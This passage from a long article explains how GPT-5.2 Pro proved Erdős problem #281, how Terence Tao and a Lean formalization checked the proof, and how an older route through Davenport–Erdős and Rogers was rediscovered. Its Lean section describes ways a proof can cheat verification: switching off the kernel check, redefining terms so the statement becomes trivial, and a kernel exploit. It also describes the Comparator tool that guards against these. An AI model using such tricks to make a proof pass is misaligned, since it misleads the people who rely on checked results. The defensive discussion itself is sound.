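where "lim sup" is the largest value that a sequence keeps coming arbitrarily close to. The lim sup of F_N(x) is the upper density of the uncovered set for the remainders aᵢ − x. If μ(C) is positive, this upper density must be positive for some x, and the hypothesis fails.

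One can also argue directly, without a contradiction. Under the hypothesis, F_N(x) tends to 0 for every x. Because the functions lie between 0 and 1, their mean values also tend to 0 by the bounded convergence theorem, another standard result. But those mean values all equal μ(C), so μ(C) = 0. This replaces the entire Birkhoff step with a few lines.

The direction of the inequality is easy to get wrong. The usual Fatou lemma is about non-negative functions and the lim inf, the smallest value that a sequence keeps coming close to. Applied to F_N, it shows that the mean of the lim inf is at most μ(C), but this upper bound cannot show that anything stays uncovered. The lower bound comes from applying the lemma to 1 − F_N, the share of the numbers from 1 to N that the classes cover. Subtracting from 1 reverses the inequality and changes the lim inf to a lim sup.

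This distinction caused a brief dispute when people were checking the proof. *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture* reports that someone ran GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly on its own argument. The model found one gap, in the second step, and suggested using Fatou's lemma to get around it. Tao objected that the lemma went in the wrong direction, a mistake he knew well because he had just taught graduate measure theory. A second look showed that the argument applied the lemma to the complement, so the direction was right and the argument was valid. The website is careless about other details, but this account fits the mathematics, because the lemma does not help when applied to C but works when applied to its complement.

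The same website reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro also judged the original proof correct. That judgment was right, but Claude Opus's mistake makes it weak evidence.

### Tao's translation

Tao recognised the proof as a variant of the Furstenberg correspondence principle, a standard tool for turning questions about the density of sets of integers into questions about measure-preserving maps. Hillel Furstenberg used it in 1977 to prove Szemerédi's theorem, that every set of integers with positive upper density contains evenly spaced sequences of any finite length. Those sequences are finite patterns, and finding one in the measure-preserving system is enough to find it in the integers. In #281, an uncovered integer must avoid infinitely many classes at once, so a finite pattern is not enough. This helps explain why, as Tao noticed, GPT-5.2 Pro's proof relied more on Birkhoff's theorem than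 such arguments usually do.

Tao checked the proof by translating it from ergodic theory into combinatorial language, replacing Birkhoff's theorem with the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, and found that the argument held. This is a stronger test than reading the original line by line, since carrying out the same strategy with different tools would probably have exposed a hidden error in it. He was also struck that the model had avoided errors with limits and quantifiers.

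The maximal inequality controls the averages of a function over all lengths at once. Tao states it in his lecture notes for functions on ordinary space, where one averages over balls of every radius around a point, but a version on the integers is enough here. Let E be a periodic set of integers with density η, and choose a number λ > 0. Call an integer t bad if, for at least one length N, E contains more than a share λ of the numbers t + 1, …, t + N. The inequality bounds the density of the bad integers by η/λ. For example, if E has density 1/100 and λ = 1/10, at most a tenth of all integers are followed by a stretch in which more than a tenth of the numbers are in E.

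A short proof works through a long interval from left to right. It starts with the first bad integer t and a stretch of length N after it in which E has more than λN members, then moves to the first bad integer that is at least t + N and repeats. The stretches don't overlap, and each step covers at most N bad integers and more than λN members of E, so the number of bad integers is at most 1/λ times the number of members of E. The last stretch may run past the end of the interval, but this doesn't affect the densities as the interval grows. Buczolich gives the corresponding inequality for measure-preserving maps, with the same bound.

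With this inequality one can find the shift for #281 without using Haar measure:

1. Suppose that no single k works for some ε. By compactness there is a list a with δₖ(a) ≥ ε for every k.
2. The numbers δₖ(a) decrease and can't fall below ε, so they converge. Choose K so large that the classes after the K-th never lower the uncovered density by more than ε/4 in total.
3. For any k > K, let E be the set of integers that the first K classes leave uncovered but the classes from K + 1 to k cover. It is periodic and has density of at most ε/4. With λ = ε/2, the maximal inequality shows that at most half of all integers are bad.
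4. So for every k there are shifts t for which the classes from K + 1 to k cover at most a share ε/2 of the remaining numbers in any stretch t + 1, …, t + N, measured against the length N. Whether t has this property depends only on its remainder modulo the period. A shift that has it for some k also has it for all smaller k.
5. Another selection argument, again choosing remainders that occur infinitely often, produces one profinite integer x that has the property for every k.
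6. After the shift by x, the first K classes leave a density of at least ε uncovered, and all the later classes together remove at most a share ε/2 of the numbers up to any N. The uncovered set therefore has lower density of at least ε/2, which contradicts the hypothesis.

For the list i (mod 4ⁱ), take K = 1. The first class leaves 3/4 of the integers uncovered, and the later classes have total density at most 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/12. With λ = 3/8, the bad shifts have density at most (1/12)/(3/8) = 2/9. The other profinite shifts, at least 7/9 of the total, each leave at least 3/8 of the positive integers uncovered. The shift by 0, which gives the original list, is bad because the later classes cover the entire 3/4 that the first class leaves.

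On Bloom's site, Tao suggested that the choice of tools may also explain why specialists had missed the argument. He regarded some version of Birkhoff's theorem or the maximal inequality as the key ingredient, and Erdős and Graham would not instinctively have used either on a problem of this sort. The theory of covering congruences, which they knew very well, looks relevant to #281 but is not needed, and Tao thought that this could have made the problem seem harder to them than it was.

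## Checking the proof in Lean

Tao checked the ideas in GPT-5.2 Pro's proof. Another participant in the thread for #281 wanted a computer to check every step, so they made a Lean version with two AI tools, Harmonic's Aristotle and Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and asked Lean experts to review it. According to the thread, the hypothesis of #281 is at line 52 of the file, the conclusion at line 56 and the main theorem at line 756.

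Lean confirms only that the theorem in the file follows from the definitions in the file. People still have to judge whether that theorem answers the question Erdős and Graham asked.

### What Lean guarantees

When someone compiles a Lean file, Lean expands each proof into a long series of elementary inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks every one, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. DeepSeek's gap could not have passed this check, because Lean would have required a proof at that point.

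Lean proofs normally rest on three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one concerns grouping objects by an equivalence relation, and one is the axiom of choice. An author can declare further axioms, even the theorem itself, and the kernel will accept a proof that merely cites them. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows any use of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

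A list of only standard axioms doesn't show which theorem the author proved. The Lean project *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* lists only the three standard axioms for its main theorem. The theorem is that, for every constant C, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points in the plane with more than n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at distance 1. This is weaker than exceeding n^(1 + c) for a fixed c > 0, which a reader can learn only from the theorem's statement.

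There are also ways to cheat, such as using a debugging option that turns off the kernel's check or redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivially true. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) mention both in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test of AI systems on 68 open Erdős problems, and therefore run every submission through a program called Comparator. It checks that the statement and every definition it depends on match a trusted copy, then has the kernel recheck the whole proof from scratch. This leaves very little to trust beyond the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox it runs in. Kernels can have bugs too, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's library of formal problem statements, mentions an exploit that Lean's developers have since fixed.

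A person has to write, or at least read, the trusted copy, because Comparator can't supply it. According to a comment by Tao reproduced in FeedBagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Boris Alexeev wrote the final statement for problem #367 by hand to guard against AI exploits and used Aristotle to complete the formalization. The job took two to three hours.

A reviewer can check the #281 file without reading most of it. A Lean definition can only use what comes before it, so the hypothesis and the conclusion depend on the first sixty or so lines and on the libraries the file imports. The reviewer has to read those lines and the statement of the main theorem, and run the axiom check. Lean's kernel checks the roughly 700 lines in between.

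### Aristotle

*Aristotle* (Achim, Best, Bietti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines informal reasoning with a search for formal proofs. One part proposes intermediate lemmas in ordinary mathematical language and translates them into Lean, and another searches for Lean proofs of them. The system performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and Harmonic published Lean proofs for five of the six.

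The proof of Erdős Problem #281 was written in prose before it was put into Lean. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle's work on #728 instead ended with a Lean proof, which *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* translates back into prose.

This order matters because a Lean proof can be correct even if the text it started from was not, since the tool may have repaired errors or gaps. On problem #650, for example, GPT-5.4 Pro found the main strategy but left a gap in one argument, which Aristotle filled while formalizing the proof. Tao's check followed the strategy of the original argument, so it is better evidence about whether GPT-5.2 Pro's own text was correct.

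How much work it takes to formalize a proof depends heavily on the results it cites. Epoch AI gives the example of the unit distance conjecture (#90), where an OpenAI model's 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had formalized. The proof of #281 uses standard analysis, much of which is already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

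### Writing #281 in Lean

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 25* is a formal statement of a neighbouring question about residue classes. In the same style, #281 could look like this:

```
theorem erdos_281 (n : ℕ → ℕ) (pos : ∀ i, 0 < n i) (inc : StrictMono n)
    (hyp : ∀ a : ℕ → ℤ,
      {x : ℕ | ∀ i, ¬ (x : ℤ) ≡ a i [ZMOD (n i)]}.HasDensity 0) :
    ∀ ε > (0 : ℝ), ∃ k : ℕ, ∀ a : ℕ → ℤ, ∃ d < ε,
      {x : ℕ | ∀ i < k, ¬ (x : ℤ) ≡ a i [ZMOD (n i)]}.HasDensity d
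```

Here n is the list of moduli and a is the list of remainders, both numbered from 0. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". `StrictMono n` requires the moduli to increase. The set on the third line is the uncovered set for the whole list, and the set on the last line is what the first k classes leave uncovered. Each part of the statement involves a choice that could change its meaning.

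**Positive or all integers.** The version above measures density among the natural numbers. Google DeepMind's library defines lower density only for orders in which finitely many elements lie below any given point, which excludes the integers as a whole. The answer to #281 is the same for the positive integers and for all integers, because changing every remainder aᵢ to −aᵢ swaps the positive and negative integers, and the hypothesis applies to both lists. For a single list of classes, however, the choice can matter. The list i (mod 4ⁱ) covers every positive integer but only about a third of the negative ones, because the first negative member of the i-th class is i − 4ⁱ, far from 0. Its uncovered set therefore has density 0 among the positive integers and about 1/3 among all integers.

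**Existence of the limit.** A Lean function must return a value for every input, so a function called "density" would return something even for a set that has no density. `HasDensity d` is instead the claim that the shares converge to d, which is false if they don't converge. In Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 697*, the existence of the density is a separate theorem from the question about its size.

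Such details have changed the answer to another problem. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved part of #741 when "density" meant exact density and proved it when the word meant upper density. The question is still open for lower density.

#281 is sturdier. The uncovered set always has a density after finitely many classes, and exact and upper density give the same hypothesis. Lower density in the hypothesis would be a weaker requirement and so would give a stronger theorem, but that theorem is also true. Birkhoff's theorem produces a shifted list whose uncovered set has an actual positive density, so its lower density is positive as well. The shorter argument from Fatou's lemma would not be enough for this version, since it only controls the upper density.

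GPT-5.2 Pro's proof doesn't use the fact that the moduli are distinct, so without `StrictMono n` the theorem would be slightly more general and still true. Adding a condition would be a more serious error. For example, if the file required the moduli to be pairwise coprime, it would prove only the easy case that follows from the product formula.

In the conclusion, "∃ k" must come before "∀ a". The reverse order gives a theorem that implies the original by Dini's theorem, although it looks much weaker, so a file that used it would lack only the last step of the proof.

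A worse mistake is to use a single list a in both the hypothesis and the conclusion. The theorem would then be that, for every a, if the uncovered set of a has density 0, the densities of its finite stages tend to 0. The list i (mod 4ⁱ) is a counterexample. But the kernel would reject any attempted proof, so the mistake would be discovered.

The errors to worry about in a Lean statement are those that make the theorem easier to prove. Suppose the hypothesis required the classes to cover every integer, for every choice of remainders. If all the moduli are larger than 1 and all the remainders are 0, the number 1 is not covered, so no such list of moduli could satisfy the hypothesis and the theorem would be vacuously true. (If 1 is a modulus, its class covers every integer and k = 1 works.) Lean would accept a proof of a few lines. The main theorem of the #281 file comes after some 700 lines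 of preparation, which is mild evidence against such an error, although an AI tool can also write a long proof of something trivial.

### Misformalization and problem #124

A formal statement that doesn't match the intended one is a misformalization. The notes on formal proofs in Tao's wiki of AI contributions include warnings about misformalization and extra axioms. These warnings apply to a growing number of results. *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 318 Erdős problems with a solution recorded in Lean by 17 October 2026.

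*Formal Conjectures* reports 291 misformalizations that contributors to Google DeepMind's library have fixed. In 48%, the formalizer misrepresented the text, for instance with a wrong quantifier or a missing hypothesis. In another 35%, the formalizer overlooked how Lean treats some object. For example, one definition required all coefficients of a polynomial to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0, so no polynomial met the definition.

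Only some misformalizations produce a false success. An audit of 100 statements in the library found 14 unfaithful ones, of which 7 were still at least as hard as the intended problem, 4 were impossible to prove as written and only 3 weakened the intended claim. According to the audit, 14 is a lower bound, even though people with relevant expertise review every contribution to the library. The file for #281 started without such a review. However, *OEIS Open* (2026) argues that conjectures about integer sequences carry relatively little risk, because they mostly involve integers and elementary operations, and #281 is nearly as simple apart from its use of density.

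Sometimes the error is in the original text. The literal wording of #728 lacked an upper bound, which made the problem trivial, and the library's contributors had to add one. The best-known case is #124. Alexeev ran Aristotle on it in November 2025, and within hours it produced a Lean proof of a problem that could be reported as open for 30 years.

The version Aristotle solved starts from some whole numbers, called bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. Subtracting 1 from each base and adding the reciprocals must give at least 1, and here 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 is exactly 1. The powers of these bases, starting from 1 for each base, are

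1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, ….

The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of numbers from this list, each used at most once. Brown's criterion, a known result, settles this. If a list in increasing order starts with 1 and no number exceeds the sum of all earlier ones by more than 1, then every positive integer is such a sum.

To apply it, let N be the next number on the list. For each base d, the earlier powers are 1, d, …, dᵉ⁻¹, where dᵉ is at least N. Their sum is (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the total over all the bases is at least N − 1. N therefore exceeds the sum of the earlier numbers by at most 1, which completes the proof.

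In a 1996 paper, Erdős and three co-authors had asked a harder question, in which the powers of each base start later, so the 1s are not available, and the bases must have no common factor. For 3, 4 and 7 the list might then begin 3, 4, 7, 9, and Brown's criterion fails at the first number. Erdős later repeated the question in two problem collections without this restriction. Bloom speculates in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, that Erdős may have meant the easy version or miswritten the hard one. Bloom considered the solved version about as hard as a competition problem, and its proof did not appear to help with the harder one.

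The formal statement of #124 also had a flaw of its own, an unintended extra hypothesis. This was harmless because, according to *Formal Conjectures*, Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The Lean proof was correct, but Erdős's original wording had left out the restriction, so checking the formal statement against that wording would not have revealed the omission.

#281 has no such second version in the background. Its short statement includes the hypothesis that makes it hard, and the easy readings discussed above would be visible in the first lines of the file. If those lines match the statement, the Lean proof settles that the answer is yes. It also complements Tao's check, since a human reader is more likely to miss a small technical gap and a kernel can't notice a wrong definition.

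In Nguyễn's discussion of #124, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard wanted confirmation, "before everyone goes crazy," that the formal statement was right and that nobody had already solved the problem in the literature. Lean cannot check the literature, and its kernel would have accepted the file for #281 even if someone had copied the proof from a textbook.

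## Searching for earlier proofs

The first searches for an earlier solution to #281, some of them with AI research tools, found nothing. Then KoishiChan, the forum user who had also searched the literature for #728, posted two known results in the thread for #281. One is in a 1936 paper by Harold Davenport and Erdős, and the other is a theorem of the British mathematician Claude Ambrose Rogers that appeared in a 1966 book. Tao followed the references and confirmed that the two results together imply the answer.

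Nobody seems to have combined the two parts of the solution before January 2026. Erdős had proved only one of them, 90 years earlier, though some readers concluded that he had published the whole solution then and later listed the problem as open.

### The older proof

The set of multiples of a list of numbers consists of the integers divisible by at least one of them. If every remainder in #281 is 0, the classes cover exactly the set of multiples of the moduli. The two theorems are:

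- **Davenport–Erdős theorem:** the lower density of a set of multiples is the limit, as k grows, of the density of the multiples of the first k numbers on the list.
- **Rogers' theorem:** for finitely many fixed moduli, the uncovered set is densest when every remainder is 0.

The proof of #281 then takes three steps.

1. Let every remainder be 0. By the hypothesis, the integers that are not multiples of any modulus have density 0. The set of multiples therefore has density 1, and so its lower density is also 1.
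2. By the Davenport–Erdős theorem, the density of the multiples of n₁, …, nₖ tends to 1 as k grows. Given ε, choose k so that this density is above 1 − ε. With remainders 0, the first k classes then leave a density of less than ε uncovered.
3. By Rogers' theorem, no other remainders for the same k moduli leave more uncovered. So δₖ(a) < ε for every list a.

For example, let the moduli be the products of two primes: 4, 6, 9, 10, 14, 15, and so on. Every whole number above 1 that is not prime is a multiple of one of them, so with remainders 0 the only uncovered integers are 1, the primes and their negatives, which have density 0. The first modulus leaves 3/4 of the integers uncovered, the first two leave 2/3, the first three 11/18 (about 0.611) and the first four 26/45 (about 0.578), so for ε = 0.6 the answer is k = 4. There are 4 × 6 × 9 × 10 = 2,160 ways to choose remainders for these four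 moduli, and by Rogers' theorem none leaves more than 26/45 of the integers uncovered.

### Rogers' theorem

For the moduli 4 and 6 the pattern repeats every 12 integers.

| Classes | Remainders mod 12 covered | Uncovered density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mod 4) and 0 (mod 6) | 0, 4, 6, 8 | 2/3 |
| 0 (mod 4) and 1 (mod 6) | 0, 1, 4, 7, 8 | 7/12 |

In the first row, both classes contain the multiples of 12, so the overlap lowers their combined density by 1/12. In the second row, one class is even and the other odd, so they don't overlap. These are the only two possible densities for 4 and 6, because any two residue classes either have no members in common or share a single class modulo the least common multiple of their moduli. Two classes with remainder 0 always overlap, so they cover the smallest density possible for their moduli.

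This reasoning is not enough for three moduli. The density covered by three classes is the sum of their densities, minus the overlap of each pair, plus the overlap of all three. Setting the remainders to 0 makes every overlap as large as possible, but while larger pairwise overlaps reduce the covered density, a larger triple overlap increases it.

Tao's blog post "Rogers' theorem on sieving" restates the theorem for finite cyclic groups, here the remainders modulo L, the least common multiple of the moduli. His proof prompted a note by Kucheriaviy (2026), in *An Analogue of Rogers' Theorem on Sieving in Commutative Rings*, which treats one factor of a ring at a time. For the integers, the argument runs as follows.

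1. Split L into powers of different primes. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a remainder modulo L amounts to one remainder for each prime power. For 4 and 6, a remainder modulo 12 is a remainder modulo 4 together with one modulo 3. Each class sets a separate condition for each prime. For example, a number is in 1 (mod 6) if it is odd and leaves remainder 1 modulo 3.
2. Choose one prime p and fix the remainders for all the other primes. This rules out some of the classes. Each class that is still possible covers a residue class modulo some power of p (or everything, if p does not divide its modulus).
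3. Whatever their remainders, these classes together cover at least as much as the largest of them. If their remainders modulo the powers of p are all 0, they consist of the multiples of various powers of p. Of any two such sets, one contains the other, so together they cover exactly as much as the largest. Changing the remainders for p to 0 therefore can't increase the coverage.
4. This is true however one fixes the remainders for the other primes, so the total coverage can't increase either. Now repeat the process with the next prime. Once every prime has had its turn, all the remainders are 0.

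The classes 0 (mod 4) and 1 (mod 6) cover 5 of the 12 remainders modulo 12. The step for p = 2 replaces 1 (mod 6) with 4 (mod 6), so the two classes cover only 0, 4, 8 and 10. The step for p = 3 then replaces 4 (mod 6) with 0 (mod 6), and the coverage stays at 4 of 12.

The covering system with moduli 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 loses more coverage. Its classes initially cover every integer, but after the step for p = 2 all of them except 0 (mod 3) contain only even numbers, so the coverage falls to 2/3 and stays there.

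The third step needs sets that fit inside one another, and the theorem can fail without them. Consider pairs of integers (x, y) instead of single integers, and take three sets: the pairs with x even, those with y even, and those with x + y even. Together they cover every pair, because if x and y are both odd, their sum is even. If one replaces "y even" with "y odd", the pairs with x odd and y even are no longer covered, and these make up a quarter of all pairs. So here the unshifted sets cover more than the shifted ones. Kucheriaviy gives a family of examples of this kind. For finite commutative rings, the note proves that the theorem holds exactly when the ring splits into local rings in which, of any two ideals, one contains the other. (Ideals are the general version of sets of multiples.)

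### Why the Davenport–Erdős theorem is not obvious

One half of the Davenport–Erdős theorem is immediate. The full set of multiples contains the multiples of the first k numbers, so its lower density is at least as large as theirs for every k. The hard half is showing that it is no larger than the limit of their densities as k grows.

The corresponding statement is false for other remainders. The classes i (mod 4ⁱ) are a counterexample because each has one member very early. With remainder 0, the first positive member of the class for n is n itself, so the class contains at most x/n of the numbers up to x. If the reciprocals of the moduli have a finite sum, this bound proves the statement for remainder 0, because the moduli after the m-th together cover at most a share 1/nₘ₊₁ + 1/nₘ₊₂ + … of the numbers up to x, and this share tends to 0 as m grows. But the hypothesis of #281 forces the sum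 to be infinite, so this case never arises.

When the sum is infinite, the set of multiples may not have a density. According to *On the densities of sets of multiples* (Erdős, Hall and Tenenbaum, 1994), mathematicians conjectured in the early 1930s that every set of multiples has a density, and Abram Besicovitch disproved this in 1934.

One can build such a set from blocks of consecutive moduli, each containing the whole numbers from N + 1 to 2N for some N. These numbers are multiples of themselves, so the block's multiples include at least half of the numbers up to 2N. But the density of the multiples among all whole numbers tends to 0 as N grows, which follows from early work of Erdős that Filaseta and colleagues cite. The decline is extremely slow, but one can choose N₁ so large that the density for its block is below 1/100, then a much larger N₂ for which it is below 1/200, then an N₃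 for which it is below 1/400, and so on.

All the blocks together form one list. The multiples of any finite part of the list have density below 1/50. But the full set of multiples contains at least half of the numbers up to 2N₁, up to 2N₂ and so on, so its upper density is at least 1/2. By the Davenport–Erdős theorem, its lower density is at most 1/50, so the share of numbers that are multiples must fall again between some of the blocks.

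A proof of #281 has to exclude a more persistent version of this. Suppose finite parts of the list never covered more than 9/10 of the integers, but at every scale some later moduli filled the remaining tenth. The set of multiples would then have density 1, and no k would work for ε = 0.05. Davenport and Erdős proved that later moduli can't do this at every scale.

### How Davenport and Erdős proved it

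Davenport and Erdös's original proof used Dirichlet series, a type of infinite sum common in number theory, and a difficult theorem of Hardy and Littlewood. In *On Sequences of Positive Integers* (1951), they replaced this proof with an elementary argument of about five pages.

The argument uses logarithmic density, which adds up the reciprocals of a set's members up to x and divides by log x, rather than counting the members. The numbers from N + 1 to 2N contribute only about log 2, or 0.69, to the sum, however large N is. This is negligible compared with log x, so a sudden burst like those in the example above hardly matters. The logarithmic density, when it exists, lies between the lower and upper density, so a set of density 1 has logarithmic density 1.

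Let A be the limit of the densities of the multiples of the first k moduli. The aim is to show that the logarithmic density of the full set of multiples is at most A.

1. Keep only the moduli whose prime factors are all among the first j primes. Their reciprocals have a finite sum, because even the reciprocals of all whole numbers built from these primes do. The easy case applies, so the multiples of these moduli have an ordinary density, which we can call Bⱼ.
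2. As j grows, Bⱼ rises to A. Any finite part of the list involves only finitely many primes, so Bⱼ eventually reaches or exceeds the density of its multiples. In the other direction, Bⱼ is itself a limit of densities that come from finitely many moduli, and none of these exceeds A.
3. It remains to bound the numbers up to x that are multiples of some modulus, but not of one built from the first j primes. To do this, consider all whole numbers whose prime factors are at most x, including those larger than x, and give each number n the weight 1/n. Their total weight is at most C log x for some constant C. Under this weighting the multiples of d have a share of exactly 1/d, just as in ordinary density, for every d built from these primes. The multiples of the moduli built from primes up to x therefore have a share of at most A, and those that the first j primes already account for have a share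 of Bⱼ. The weight of the rest is at most C(A − Bⱼ) log x.
4. The logarithmic density of the full set of multiples is therefore at most Bⱼ + C(A − Bⱼ). As j grows, this tends to A.

In #281 the set of multiples has logarithmic density 1, so A must be 1, as the second step of the older proof requires. The argument also shows that the logarithmic density of any set of multiples exists and equals its lower density.

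### Comparing the two proofs

Both proofs have to pass from an infinite list of congruence classes to finite initial parts of that list, and then show that one k works for every choice of remainders.

| | Older proof | GPT-5.2 Pro's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis used for | Remainders 0 only | Every choice of remainders |
| From the infinite list to finite stages | Davenport–Erdős theorem, for one list | Haar measure and Birkhoff's theorem, for every list |
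| One k for every choice | Rogers' theorem | Dini's theorem |
| What it shows about k | The smallest k is the one for the set of multiples | Some k exists |

GPT-5.2 Pro's proof needs a limit argument for every list of remainders, while the older proof needs one for only a single list and then compares that list with all the others among finitely many classes.

The proofs also deal differently with sparse late classes that cover too much near the start. GPT-5.2 Pro shifted the remainders to a list for which this doesn't happen. Davenport and Erdős could keep the remainders at 0, which makes a sparse class start late, and they used logarithmic density to control what was left.

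The older proof establishes a stronger theorem, since it needs the hypothesis for only one choice of remainders. Applying it to the products of two primes requires knowing only that the primes have density 0, whereas applying #281 as Erdős and Graham worded it would require checking every possible list of remainders first. The older proof also gives the smallest k that works. This is the k for the set of multiples, because remainders of 0 are one of the choices that k has to handle. It can be found without comparing all n₁ × n₂ × ⋯ × nₖ choices.

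GPT-5.2 Pro's method is also more flexible, because it still works if the uncovered set is only assumed to have lower density 0 for every choice of remainders. Assuming this only when all remainders are 0 is not enough, as a change to Besicovitch's example shows. If its blocks run from N + 1 to KN, with K increasing from block to block and N large enough to keep the densities small, the uncovered set has lower density 0, but finite parts of the list still cover less than 1/50.

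The method also works for pairs of integers if one averages over larger and larger squares. Rogers' inequality is false for pairs, so the older proof doesn't extend to them in the same way.

Which proof is shorter depends on what the reader already accepts. The older proof fits in a paragraph if the reader accepts the two theorems it uses. Proving those as well takes the five pages of Davenport and Erdős and the proof of Rogers' theorem. GPT-5.2 Pro's written proof is longer than a paragraph, but its tools are in standard textbooks. The version that uses averages instead of Birkhoff's theorem is probably the quickest complete proof for someone who knows measure theory.

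### Why the older route was missed

Rogers never published his theorem. Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth included it on pages 242–244 of their 1966 book *Sequences*, with a footnote describing it as "unpublished; communicated to the authors by Professor Rogers". Tao could find only three later works that cited it, from 1996, 2007 and 2008. As far as he could tell, the result was not available online, which he thought could explain why AI tools missed it too.

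That explanation is only partly right. One of the three works, the 2007 paper by Filaseta and colleagues, is free to read online and states the theorem in full, though without a proof. Its five authors, all specialists, did not know of the theorem until the French number theorist Gérald Tenenbaum told them about it.

Tenenbaum evidently knew both halves of the older proof, since his 1994 paper with Erdős and Richard Hall opens with the Davenport–Erdős theorem. After KoishiChan's discovery, Tao wrote to Tenenbaum about #281, and Tenenbaum speculated that "the formulation [of the problem] has been altered in some way". Perhaps Erdős and Graham had meant to ask something harder, and a condition was changed or lost before publication. This had happened with #124, where Erdős left out a restriction when he repeated the question.

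Tao thought it more likely that Rogers' theorem had not become widely known. He thought Erdős might not have recalled it when he and Graham compiled their long list of problems. Erdős had some reason to know the theorem, since Halberstam and Roth had used it mainly to simplify the proof of one of his own theorems.

Another question in the same 1980 survey supports Tao's view. *Proving it is impossible; on Erdős problem #278* (Cambie, 2025) quotes Erdős and Graham asking, for a finite set of moduli, how small the uncovered density can be and whether the worst choice is to take all the remainders equal. Equal remainders leave the same density uncovered as remainders of 0, because they only shift the pattern, so the second part of the question is whether Rogers' theorem is true. Erdős and Graham would hardly have asked this if they had remembered the theorem, and without it they had no obvious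 way to reduce #281 to the 1936 result. This doesn't rule out a change in the wording of #281, but no such change is needed as an explanation.

### Simpson's observation

The second part of #278 also has an answer in print. In 1986 R. J. Simpson published a paper on exact coverings of the integers in the journal *Discrete Mathematics*. A copy of the page on Bloom's site, *Problem #278*, credits him with showing that the covered density is always at least

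∑ 1/nᵢ − ∑ 1/[nᵢ, nⱼ] + ∑ 1/[nᵢ, nⱼ, nₗ] − …,

where the square brackets stand for the least common multiple and the sums run over single moduli, pairs, triples and so on. Equal remainders achieve this bound.

This is the same inequality as Rogers', because covering at least as much as remainders 0 do means leaving at most as much uncovered. The formula gives the density of the multiples of the moduli by adding their individual densities, subtracting the overlaps of pairs, and so on. For 4 and 6 it gives 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/3, which leaves 2/3 uncovered, as in the table above. Davenport and Erdös open their 1951 paper with an equivalent formula. Kucheriaviy also describes Simpson's lemma as equivalent to Rogers' theorem and obtained independently.

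The first part of #278, about the remainders that cover the most integers, is much harder. Cambie shows that if moduli may repeat, even deciding whether some choice covers every integer is NP-hard, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. He credits an OpenAI model with this observation. Solving #281 requires only the case of the remainders that cover the least, which Rogers and Simpson had settled.

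The copy of the #278 page dates from 14 January 2026, a few days before Somani posted his proof. So the finite inequality that completes the older proof was already on Bloom's site, in a form that didn't depend on Rogers or on a book from 1966. The site's page for #486 also cites the Davenport–Erdős theorem. But the page for #281 mentioned neither result, and a search for the problem's statement would not have led to them, because #278 concerns finitely many moduli and the Davenport–Erdős theorem covers only remainders of 0. To see that the two results applied, someone first had to notice that the worst case in #281 is when every remainder is 0.

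## Deciding whether an open problem was solved

By 19 January 2026, both proofs of #281, the model's and the older one that KoishiChan had pieced together, looked sound. The remaining question was whether GPT-5.2 Pro had solved an open problem or found a second proof of something the literature already implied. Terence Tao gave the first answer when he read the proof and the second a day or so later, though his view of the mathematics had not changed.

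### Tao's two verdicts

In his first comment in the thread, which began "Very nice!", Tao was impressed less by the method than by the absence of mistakes in exchanging limits or quantifiers, which he called the main pitfall of the problem. He wrote that earlier generations of language models "would almost certainly have fumbled these delicate issues". Someone gave DeepSeek the same prompt, and its proof contained an error of this kind.

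He then added the result to his wiki of AI contributions. In October 2025, OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Many more people then began trying AI tools on the site's problems, and the wiki grew out of the need to track what the tools had actually done. As of January 2026, Section 1 listed AI results on problems with no earlier solution found, and Section 2 listed those where an earlier human solution had turned up afterwards. According to a Scientific American summary of the wiki, reproduced by Human Progress, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October, mostly by searching the literature. In at least two cases, a model had constructed an original proof for a previously unsolved problem with little human input.

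Tao put #281 in Section 1 and called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" so far. He did not explain the phrase, but a comparison with #728, from two weeks earlier, makes it clear. Tao had described #728 as solved "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt, and in a version that the site's users had reconstructed because Erdős's own wording was faulty. Similar results with similar proofs already existed. For #281, the model answered the original question in one reply, and nobody knew of anything similar in print.

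After KoishiChan's references were confirmed, Tao moved the entry to Section 2, noting that the new proof was "still rather different from the literature proof". The move reflected what people now knew about the literature, not the quality of the proof. Any Section 1 listing is provisional, because someone could still find an old paper that requires moving it, however thoroughly people have searched.

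Tao also thought the problem was "safely within reach of a competent combinatorial ergodic theorist", meaning someone who uses measure-preserving maps to study sets of integers. Even they would need some thought to translate it into that setting. In his view, the people who had looked at #281 were mostly experts in probabilistic combinatorics and covering congruences, and so had the wrong training for it. He explained Erdős and Graham's failure to solve it in much the same way, saying the problem didn't suit their usual tools.

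That accounts for only one of the two routes, since the other starts from Erdős's own theorem and needs only Rogers' theorem besides.

### Reports that kept the first verdict

The first verdict was reported more widely than the second. The Decoder quoted "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" but did not mention the move to Section 2. It also quoted the phrase "rather different", which Tao used in the sentence announcing the move. A reader would take the phrase as further praise for a new solution. Blockchain.News and Hüseynzadə's article also kept the first verdict.

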